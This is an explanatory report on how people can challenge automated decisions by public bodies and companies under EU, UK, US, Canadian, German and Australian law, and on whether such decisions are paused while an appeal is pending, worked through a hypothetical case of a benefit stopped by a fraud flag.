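# Appealing Automated Decisions: Grounds of Challenge and When Execution Should Pause

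## Automated decisions, appeals and execution

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an organisation that software makes or largely determines. Benefit offices use such software to grant and stop payments, traffic authorities to issue speeding fines, banks to refuse loans and online platforms to close accounts. The decision-maker is the public body or company that uses the system and answers for the result, however much of the work the software does. An appeal is any request to reconsider a decision, made to someone who has the power to change it, such as a senior official in the same office, a complaints team, a tribunal or a court.

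In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, used the term "automated decision-making" for both machine-learning systems whose answers their programmers cannot predict and simple computerised decision trees that lead an official through a case in stages. He cited a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office in which 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI.

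In principle, people can challenge automated decisions that affect them. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared legal systems from Estonia to China and found none that exempts automated decisions from judicial review. The right is harder to use in practice, because a person who does not know that a program was involved, or how it works, has little to put in the appeal. Every appeal raises the questions of what the person can argue and what happens to the decision while the appeal is pending.

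### Output, decision and execution

In a hypothetical case, a social security office pays a woman 900 euros a month. A fraud model compares her claim with a register of wages, finds undeclared earnings recorded under her name, and flags the claim. The flag automatically stops her payment the same day, without anyone at the office opening her file. She finds out when the money doesn't arrive, and says the wages belong to somebody else.

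The flag is an output, which is a score, category or recommendation that a program produces from data. The decision is the act that changes the claimant's legal position, here the finding that the office no longer owes her the money. Execution puts the decision into effect, so 900 euros do not reach her account. In an office that runs on paper, these steps take time and often pass through different hands, which gives staff a chance to check the file, warn the claimant and hear an objection.

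Courts have recognised rights that apply between a decision and its execution. In 1984 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a government ban on national trade unions at GCHQ, a British intelligence centre. The minister made the decision on 22 December 1983, and the government announced it on 25 January 1984. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, held that the unions could normally expect to hear the reason for the decision and comment on it before the government acted. The unions still lost, because the government showed that advance notice risked disruption that would harm national security. Software that stops a payment as soon as it raises a flag leaves no time for the person affected to comment first.

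Many automated systems produce an output but do not act on it. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, sorted the tools that European migration and asylum authorities use into automated triage, which assigns a case to a caseworker; automated suspicion, which marks someone for investigation; and automated evidence, such as a facial-recognition match, which helps to prove a fact. A British tool for detecting sham marriages is an example of automated suspicion. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding, but an official had to order each of those steps. The flag on the woman's claim is also a suspicion, but the office treated it as a finding. The EU's Court of Justice has not allowed this in at least one field, the automated analysis of communications data for terrorist threats. Its 2020 ruling, which Palmiotto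 discusses, required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure against the individual.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. In American federal law, by contrast, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (5 U.S.C. § 704) allows courts to review final agency action, and preliminary steps generally have to wait until that review. A claimant whom a system has only flagged might therefore have nothing to challenge yet. Ferrari Zumbini reports that lawyers still dispute whether an automatic rejection is a final decision, open to appeal at once, or a preliminary step. The dispute matters because time limits are short. English law normally allows three months at most for judicial review, and Sales has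 urged courts to extend that limit more readily where an opaque system made the decision.

### Who decides, and what a reviewer can do

A speed camera system can issue a fine without any human involvement. In other cases, an official approves a decision generated by software. EU data protection law reserves its special safeguards for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which regulators interpret to include decisions where a person is involved but has no meaningful role. Under their guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

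The definition at the head of this section is deliberately wider. It includes decisions that a human formally signs if the software largely determined them. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal shows why. As Palmiotto recounts, the risk-scoring system there did not make the decisions itself, yet thousands of families fell into debt, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children in care. The woman would be no better off if an official at the social security office had clicked "confirm" on a list of two hundred flags. Meaningful human review would help her, which means reconsideration by a person with the information, time and power to change the result.

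In merits review, the reviewer decides what the right decision is and can substitute it for the original, while in legality review the reviewer decides only whether the decision-maker acted lawfully. Lord Roskill, another of the GCHQ judges, adopted an earlier judge's description of judicial review as "not an appeal from a decision", which uses "appeal" in a narrower sense than this report does. According to Sales, English courts conducting judicial review ordinarily hear no oral evidence and seldom resolve disputes of fact.

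The difference is large for the woman because a merits reviewer can compare the wage register with her payslips, conclude that the earnings are not hers and restore the payment. A court that reviews legality may find a fault and still leave the office free to reach the same result lawfully. French law is even more favourable to the office. *Sanction du principe de légalité* (2013), a textbook chapter on the review of administrative acts, describes a 2004 judgment that allows an authority to save its decision by giving the court a new, lawful reason during the case. One condition is that the authority would have made the same decision for that reason from the start.

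### The four grounds

A ground of appeal is the kind of fault the person alleges. A person who appeals on authority alleges that the law did not allow the decision-maker to take this decision, or to let software take it. A person who appeals on evidence alleges that the facts were wrong or did not support the conclusion. A person who appeals on process alleges that the decision-maker skipped a step it owed them, such as notice, reasons or a hearing. A person who appeals on proportionality alleges that the measure was too severe for the facts or for its purpose.

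Administrative lawyers will recognise all of these. The French jurist Laferrière had sorted the grounds for annulling an official act into four categories by 1887. *Maintaining legality*, an English-language account of French law, treats the French grounds as an influence on European Union law, and the grounds in Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) clearly resemble them. The table sets the modern categories side by side.

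| Ground | U.S. Code, section 706 | Lord Diplock, House of Lords, 1984 | European Union, Article 263 | France, from *Sanction du principe de légalité* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Excess of statutory jurisdiction or authority | Illegality | Lack of competence; misuse of powers | Lack of competence; misuse of power |
| Evidence | No substantial evidence; unwarranted by the facts | No separate head; in part irrationality | Not named | Error of fact; wrong legal classification of the facts |
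| Process | Failure to observe procedure required by law | Procedural impropriety | Breach of an essential procedural requirement | Faults of procedure and of form |
| Proportionality | No separate head; nearest is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" | Irrationality; proportionality only as a possible future ground | Not named; arguable as breach of a rule of law | No separate head; depends on how closely the judge reviews |

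Process is the closest match. Authority matches more loosely than it appears to, because Lord Diplock's illegality covers any failure to understand or apply the law that governs a power. It would include the error of an office that had the power to stop payments but misread the income limit. French courts would treat that as an error of law, separate from lack of competence. Error of law and lack of competence both belong under authority in the fourfold scheme, since in each case the law did not permit what the decision-maker did.

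Challenges to the evidence fit the established grounds of review least well. Neither Lord Diplock's heads nor Article 263 mentions facts, although wrong data and weak inferences are among the most obvious ways a fraud model can fail. The American substantial evidence test applies where a court reviews the record of a formal hearing, which an automated stop will rarely have produced. French courts, by contrast, have annulled decisions for factual error since 1916, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, overturned the removal of a mayor. The government had falsely accused him of having a coffin carried into the cemetery through a hole in the wall. *Les cas d'ouverture du recours pour excès de pouvoir* (2019) lists error of fact with error of law and manifest error among the faults in an act's reasons.

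Proportionality is a recent addition to English law. In 1984 Lord Diplock mentioned it as a test the courts might one day adopt, and four decades later Sales says it applies "in some cases". French judges vary the strictness of their review. For many discretionary decisions, they intervene only if there is a manifest error. In 1990, for example, the Council of State found dismissal too harsh for a gendarme who had stolen goods of little value from a supermarket. In police matters, they have checked since a 1933 judgment whether the measure fits the facts exactly.

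French law groups arguments about competence, procedure and form as "external" legality, and arguments about content, purpose and reasons as "internal" legality. A claimant who raises arguments from only one group before the deadline generally cannot add arguments from the other later, and may lose the case as a result. Careful lawyers therefore plead at least one argument from each group.

All the lists in the table concern public power. Lord Diplock confined judicial review to decision-makers who get their power from public law, not only from a private agreement. If a bank refuses a customer a loan or a platform closes their account, the customer has to rely on contract, data protection law (which binds both companies and public bodies) or rules for the particular industry. The same four kinds of argument are still useful, but each needs a separate legal basis.

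### The 900-euro case on each ground

On authority, the woman would argue that the law allows the office to stop a payment when an official finds undeclared income, and that no official found anything. Sales says the "first and fundamental question" for any public body that wants to automate is whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. He warns that a power officials may exercise on a minister's behalf does not necessarily extend to a program. If she won on this ground, the ruling could affect many other people, because the same objection would apply to every payment the system stopped in the same way.

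On evidence, she would argue that the wages belong to another person with the same name, and send her payslips and bank statements in support. She could add that a match in a register justifies an inquiry but does not prove fraud.

Her process argument is close to Lord Diplock's statement that a person whom the decision-maker has allowed to enjoy a benefit may expect to keep it until they have been given a rational ground for withdrawing it and an opportunity to comment. The office gave her neither. But courts do not annul a decision for every procedural error. American courts must consider whether the error was prejudicial, and the French Council of State has held since 2011 that a procedural fault counts only if it could have influenced the decision or deprived the person of a safeguard. Her case is strong under either rule because the office did not hear her at all, though winning may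 get her only a fresh decision.

She can argue proportionality even if the wages are hers. Suppose they come to 150 euros a month. She would argue that the office should have asked for an explanation or reduced the payment, and that stopping all 900 euros was excessive. She can plead this together with her other arguments.

Any of these appeals takes time, and the payment has already stopped. If the office needs four months to answer, she goes without 3,600 euros. Winning may bring her the arrears, but it will not reverse an eviction in the third month. If the office keeps paying and she loses, it has to recover 3,600 euros from someone who may have spent them on rent. Pausing a decision means holding back its execution, wholly or partly, until someone decides the appeal; courts call this a stay or a suspension. Under some laws, filing an appeal automatically pauses the decision, a rule known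 as suspensive effect. Under others, she must ask for interim relief, a temporary order that comes before the ruling on the appeal, and meet the legal test for it. Because the office stopped her money on the day of the flag, a pause would mean restarting the payment. Her appeal therefore raises the question of whether she receives the 900 euros while she waits, which is separate from whether the office was right.

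## Which laws give a right to appeal an automated decision

A claimant whose benefit stops can usually appeal under ordinary social security law, whether an official or a program stopped it. Since 2018, legislators in Europe and North America have added rights that apply specifically when software makes or contributes to a decision. These rights matter most to customers of companies, who have no administrative appeal. The laws cover different decisions, and only some apply to a fraud flag like the one in the 900-euro case.

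### The right to contest in EU data protection law

The best-known right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data), authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

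Article 22(3) gives a right of appeal when a decision relies on the contract or consent exception. The controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must itself contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. A benefits office will normally rely on this exception, so the woman in the 900-euro case would have to look for her right to contest in the national statute that permits automatic stops. If there is no such statute, she has a strong argument that the office lacked the authority to make the decision automatically.

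Only natural persons hold these rights, so a company cannot use them when a platform closes its account. The reviewer works for the controller, and the GDPR sets no test for judging the original decision. Article 12 gives the controller one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and two more months if the request is complex. A person who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the national data protection authority or sue.

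### Scores that another company relies on

In credit scoring, one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered false. According to the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights on the grounds that they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

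The Wiesbaden court worried that people would lose protection if the bank alone were treated as making the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank lacked the information to do so. The CJEU agreed that Article 22 applied to SCHUFA. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA produced that probability automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

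A person with a bad score can therefore challenge the agency that holds the data as well as the bank. The same reasoning might apply to a private contractor that runs a fraud model for a benefits office, if the office stops payments whenever the contractor sends a flag.

Under the ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how the buyer uses it, as Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A score is a decision if a bank rejects everyone below a threshold, but may not be if the bank weighs it with other evidence. The agency, however, has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how a buyer will use their scores. Genicot suggests treating all credit scores as decisions, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the buyer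 does. Even if all scores counted as decisions, an agency that corrected one could not make a bank lend.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, reproduces a recital on Article 22 that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A loan applicant could then no longer argue that the bank had no need to automate because a loan officer could have decided. The recital does not mention the right to contest, but that right comes with the contract exception, so widening the exception could increase the number of decisions people have a right to contest.

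The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position may differ from the February draft. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a text. It is expected to adopt its position in February 2027, with talks between the institutions to follow, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form, and anyone who contests a decision now can rely on it.

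### Explanations and complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It gives people a right to an explanation and a right to complain, but does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

The right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) makes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, as well as systems for credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 excludes Annex III systems used in critical infrastructure.

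Article 86 does not require that the decision be "solely" automated, so an official's signature would not defeat a request. The right could therefore help people in cases like the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. However, the software has to be an AI system as the Act defines it. A program that only matches names against a wage register, using rules that people wrote, may not qualify.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's right to an explanation therefore takes priority where it applies. It wants consumers to ask the deployer for an explanation first, then complain to a regulator if the answer suggests a breach of the AI Act.

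Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on the market, even if the system never affected them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not require it to rule on the individual decision or restore a payment. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum's overview of the 2026 amendments, reports that several member states had still not appointed an authority, so some complainants may not have one to write to.

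### Whether Article 86 moved to December 2027

Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the obligations of those who build and use them. It does not affect Articles 85 and 86, which are in Chapter IX.

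A deployer who receives a request today can still resist it on two grounds. First, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. Second, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

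A claimant can reasonably answer the classification point by arguing that the legislators chose which chapters to postpone and did not include Article 86, which refers directly to the list in Annex III. Article 111(2) is harder to answer because it limits how the whole Act applies to older systems. If the decision was fully automated, a claimant in December 2026 would do better to request an explanation under the GDPR and cite Article 86 as an additional basis.

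Operators will still dispute which systems count as high-risk after 2027. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that they can argue that their system fits an exception to that category. If they succeed, they owe no explanation under Article 86.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The EU's Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions, with listed exceptions, while the UK articles generally allow them but set tighter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records or ethnic origin.

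In return, the safeguards in Article 22C apply to every significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the woman in the 900-euro case lived in Leeds, she could rely on these safeguards directly, even if a statute authorised the automatic stop.

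A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement and add detail to the safeguards. The Act removed an older provision on decisions authorised by law, which gave the person a month to ask for reconsideration and the controller a month to respond. Article 22C sets no comparable deadlines. Since June 2026, controllers have had a separate duty to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and deal with them without undue delay.

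### People who work through platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who deliver food, drive passengers or do other work through an app the most detailed European right to appeal an automated decision. It covers decisions that an automated system makes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a manager approve the output. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

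Article 11 of the directive entitles the worker to an explanation and a review. If the platform restricts an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, as can a representative where national law or practice allows. The platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

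Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private platform, and has to persuade a court to interpret existing national law in line with it.

Article 11 also excludes self-employed workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on fairness between platforms and businesses. They have to use that regulation's complaints procedure instead. The proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR would also repeal the 2019 regulation. However, the February draft from the Council of the European Union would temporarily keep the regulation's provisions on account restrictions and complaints, because the Platform Work Directive refers to them.

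### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal right to contest automated decisions by companies. Colorado will introduce a state right on 1 January 2027, when Senate Bill 26-189 takes effect. The act covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, according to its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). After an adverse outcome, consumers will be able to ask to have factually wrong personal data corrected and to receive meaningful human review and reconsideration.

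The act covers technology that materially influences a decision, even if a human makes the decision. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The firm also lists exclusions, including fraud prevention technologies and content moderation. A Colorado office that stopped a benefit because of a fraud flag could therefore argue that the act did not apply, even though public benefits are among the areas it covers. The deployer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could use that phrase to refuse reviews that cost too much for the sums involved, and consumers are least likely to hire a lawyer when those sums are small.

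Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, so a consumer cannot sue under it if the company ignores a request. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give the company 60 days to fix the violation, if it can be fixed, before enforcing the act. The Attorney General must also adopt rules on what companies have to disclose after an adverse outcome. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until at least 26 October, with final rules due before 1 January. Davis Polk says the start date depends on those rules being completed.

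The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part applies to companies above certain thresholds, not to public authorities. It covers significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

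The main right in California is to opt out of automated decision-making technology. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Californians have no unconditional right of appeal, because the business can offer the opt-out instead. If it offers the appeal, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information the consumer submits. The opt-out also has exceptions for some decisions on hiring, admissions and the allocation of work.

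### Canada's federal directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. It is an internal instruction, not a statute, issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the administration. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it could apply to a fraud model that supported a decision to stop a federal benefit.

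The directive requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of the decision and tell them how to challenge it. It does not create a new tribunal or procedure, so a claimant uses whatever recourse the benefits legislation already provides. The claimant can cite the directive as evidence of how the department should have acted.

Before using a system, the department must also assign it one of four impact levels. Decisions at level I have brief effects that are easy to reverse, while those at level IV have permanent and irreversible effects. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

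### Rules and standards, procedure and substance

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify rights to contest in two ways. A law can set a rule, with defined steps, deadlines and responsibilities, or a standard, such as "suitable measures", which lets the decision-maker design the procedure. The right itself can be procedural, which guarantees that someone will consider the objection, or substantive, which also establishes what counts as a wrong decision and what the person is then entitled to.

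The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the schemes studied, is a substantive rule. It defines billing errors, gives a cardholder 60 days to report one and the issuer at most 90 days to resolve it, and bars the issuer from collecting the disputed sum in the meantime. The table classifies the laws above in the same way.

| Law | Rule or standard | Procedural or substantive |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Standard: minimum safeguards, with no set procedure for the review | Procedural |
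| AI Act, Article 85 | Standard: the authority takes the complaint into account | Procedural: no remedy for the complainant |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Standard: "clear and meaningful" explanation | Procedural; supports an appeal but is not one |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Standard, which ministers can make more detailed | Procedural |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Rule: written reply within two weeks | Mostly procedural; substantive where the platform must correct or compensate |
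| Colorado SB 26-189 | Standard: "meaningful" and "commercially reasonable" review | Procedural for the review; substantive for correcting false data |
| California regulations | Rule: the reviewer's authority and tasks | Procedural |
| Canada's directive | Standard: departments point to existing recourse | Procedural |

Most of these rights are procedural standards, the weakest kind for the person affected, because the company designs the review and no legal test determines when it must reverse its decision. A lender can comply by having a trained employee reread the file and confirm the refusal.

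A substantive right can make an appeal much easier to win. In Colorado, a consumer whose file contains another person's debt can demand a correction, and the lender then has to reconsider using the corrected data. A consumer who accepts the data but thinks the model's conclusion is unreasonable has only the procedural right to a review. Platform workers are in between, because the platform's duty to correct a decision depends on rights in other laws, such as those on pay or discrimination.

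### Whether the decision takes effect during the review

None of these rights automatically pauses the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR contains nothing on execution, and a controller can enforce its decision for the full three months it may take to answer. The closest thing to a pause is in Article 18, which is not specific to automated decisions. A person who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the controller to restrict use of the data while checking it. If the woman in the 900-euro case disputed the wage record, the office would generally have to stop using it for new decisions during the check, with exceptions, including for important public interests. Article 18 does not oblige the office to restart a payment it has already stopped.

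The AI Act leaves other laws to determine whether a challenged decision is paused. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, refers to the effective remedies that EU and national law already provide. A claimant who wants a pause must seek it under those laws, because requesting an explanation or complaining to a regulator will not pause the decision. The UK's Article 22C does not provide a pause either, so a British claimant has to look to the benefits rules or ask a court for interim relief.

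The Platform Work Directive requires that a human make the decision to close a worker's account and that the platform give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A platform that meets both conditions can still close a courier's account on Monday and review the closure over the next two weeks, while the courier earns nothing on the platform. Business users have more protection because the 2019 regulation generally requires 30 days' notice before a platform ends its whole service to them, with exceptions for cases such as repeated breaches of its terms. They can complain during the notice period, but a complaint does not extend it.

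In Colorado, the company has up to 30 days after an adverse outcome to tell the consumer about the technology's role in the decision and the right to review. By then, an insurer may have ended the cover or a landlord may have let the flat to someone else. In California, if a consumer opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop using the technology on their data within 15 business days, but it need not reverse a decision it has already made. A business that offers a human appeal instead of the opt-out need not wait for the result before acting on the decision.

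Canada's directive comes closest to the considerations that govern a pause, because its impact levels reflect how long an effect lasts and whether it can be reversed. These levels determine how much human involvement is needed before a decision is made. After the decision, the ordinary law on the benefit determines whether payment continues during an appeal.

General procedural law therefore determines whether execution is paused. For decisions by public bodies, each country's rules on suspensive effect and interim relief apply. Against a bank or a platform, the customer usually has to ask a civil court for an injunction, unless the contract or a special rule provides for a delay. On the day she discovers that the money is missing, the woman in the 900-euro case should ask for a person to review the flag and separately request, under her country's appeal rules, that the payments resume until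 that person has decided.

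## Appeals on authority: was the system allowed to decide?

An appeal on authority challenges the power to make a decision, so the claimant can win without showing that the result was wrong. It can raise four questions. Did the decision-maker have the power to make this kind of decision? Could it use software to exercise that power? Did the law require discretion (choosing between lawful outcomes in light of the individual case) that the software could not exercise? Did the system stay within the task the decision-maker had given it? A failure on any of these points can make the decision unlawful. In the 900-euro case, the office plainly has the power to stop benefits for undeclared income, so the woman would focus on the other three questions.

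### Whether the body had the power

Most benefits offices and tax authorities can point to a statute that gives them their powers. In a large American case, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump had created to cut spending, could not. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research in the humanities, sent notices cancelling more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two young DOGE employees had chosen which grants to cancel, partly with the help of ChatGPT.

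Justin Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grant projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He required it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. Fox copied the answers into the lists from which DOGE selected grants to cancel.

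In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge in New York declared the cancellations unlawful (McMahon, 2026). Her ruling on authority depended on who had made the decisions, not on the use of ChatGPT. Congress had given power over grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. The government argued that the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had made the final decisions, since the notices carried his name, but McMahon called his name on them "a fig leaf". McDonald had asked Fox to spare some of the grants, while conceding in the same email that "it's your decision". DOGE staff rejected his request, wrote the notices and typed his signature.

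The government also relied on the president's executive orders. McMahon held that an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld, and that these orders gave DOGE only an advisory role in any case. Her reasoning on authority would be the same if Fox had read every application himself, so it does not settle whether the chairperson could lawfully have used ChatGPT to sort the grants.

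Claimants in the United States ordinarily use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that a decision exceeded statutory authority. The Act applies only to agencies, and the government had argued in other litigation that DOGE was not an agency for the purposes of freedom of information law. McMahon therefore used an older form of review for officials who act plainly outside their powers. This test is harder to meet, because showing that an official misread a statute is not enough.

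The claimants also needed evidence. In 2025, before the government had disclosed its files, McMahon found that they had not shown that their argument about DOGE's powers was likely to succeed. She paused the cancellations mainly because they probably violated free speech. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after she ordered it to add the missing material. An appeal on authority can therefore depend on facts as well as law, because a claimant may have to find out who really decided before a court can rule.

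### Whether software could exercise the power

Statutes usually give powers to a person, such as a minister or the head of a department. A minister cannot decide every case, so English law allows officials to act in the minister's name under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case. Sales warned that this power may not extend to a program. Sales also questions whether statutes that let an official delegate decisions to another human allow delegation to a program, because legislators will often not have thought about automation when they passed them.

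Sales sees little difficulty if an official actively decides each case and uses AI as an aid. If the system decides alone, or an official supervises it without looking at individual cases, a claimant can argue that the nature of the decision has changed and that the body needs a new legal power.

An Australian court has questioned whether a computer's output is a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich owed income tax and accrued interest. A tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum that appeared to include the interest. Pintarich paid the lump sum. The tax office then asked for the interest, explaining that the officer had not checked the letter's wording and had never decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court agreed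 with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that there was no such mental process behind the letter.

Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, because software can now make part or all of a decision without any human thought. The majority's approach is also uncomfortable for people who deal with the state, because Pintarich could not rely on an official letter when the officer had not gone through the mental process of deciding, and he had no way of knowing that.

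The same reasoning could help the woman in the 900-euro case. If nobody at the office decided anything, the office had no basis for withholding her money. But laws on appeals and judicial review often apply only to "decisions", so the office might reply that she has nothing to challenge. She would do best to argue that the stop was not a decision and, if the court disagrees, that it was an unlawful one.

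Legislators can remove much of this uncertainty. Australian social security law allows the department head to use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. In the humanities case, McMahon reached a comparable result without such a statute, though only for constitutional purposes. She held that AI classifications become the government's own when it adopts them, so it could not blame ChatGPT for discrimination. Her ruling concerned responsibility for harm, which is a separate question from the one in *Pintarich*, whether an official had used a legal power. An authority can be responsible for what its software does even if it had no power to let the software do it.

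### Whether the law required discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has limited when an authority may issue an administrative act, a binding decision in an individual case, entirely by automatic means. A legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the authority's freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, and statutes often signal it with the word "may". A margin of assessment applies to deciding whether the conditions are met at all, in matters where courts largely defer to the authority, such as marking an examination.

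Suppose every resident with a registered car is entitled to a parking permit at a fixed price, and a regulation lets the city issue permits automatically. Software can then handle the whole application. If the city "may" withdraw a permit after misuse, software can collect the evidence, but an official has to choose between withdrawal, a warning and no action. This would be true even if a regulation permitted automatic withdrawal, because a fully automated decision must also leave no room for discretion.

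Section 35a covers only acts that are entirely automated, so an authority can avoid it by giving the final decision to an official. More specific legislation can displace it, and social benefits have their own procedural code. Under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. That section does not exclude discretionary decisions. If the woman in the 900-euro case lived in Germany, she would have to argue that an unexplained match in a wage register was a reason to involve an official.

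Sometimes the law starts to require discretion after an agency has built its system. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, reported on hundreds of job seekers whose payments a government system had cancelled automatically. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that cancellation required discretion, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically. The findings came a few years after Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for calculating welfare debts from averaged income.

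The Australian rule that treats a computer's decision as the department head's own could not make these cancellations lawful. It determines who made the decision, but a department head who cancelled a payment without considering the person's circumstances would also have broken the law. Even where a statute permits automation, a person may therefore still have grounds to object that discretion was not properly exercised.

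English courts would apply the rule against fettering discretion to the same facts. The rule requires an official with a discretionary power to consider each case on its merits and be prepared to depart from policy. Sales mentions a Home Secretary who broke this rule by acting as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. He thinks it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it, and that such systems may have to be limited to flagging cases for an official to examine.

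In the same November 2025 lecture, he doubted that AI was yet suited to evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is of good character. That doubt may not last, because AI is improving quickly. But if Parliament gave the judgement to a particular official, the legal objection would remain, because even a better judgement by someone or something else would not be that official's.

### Discretion written into code in advance

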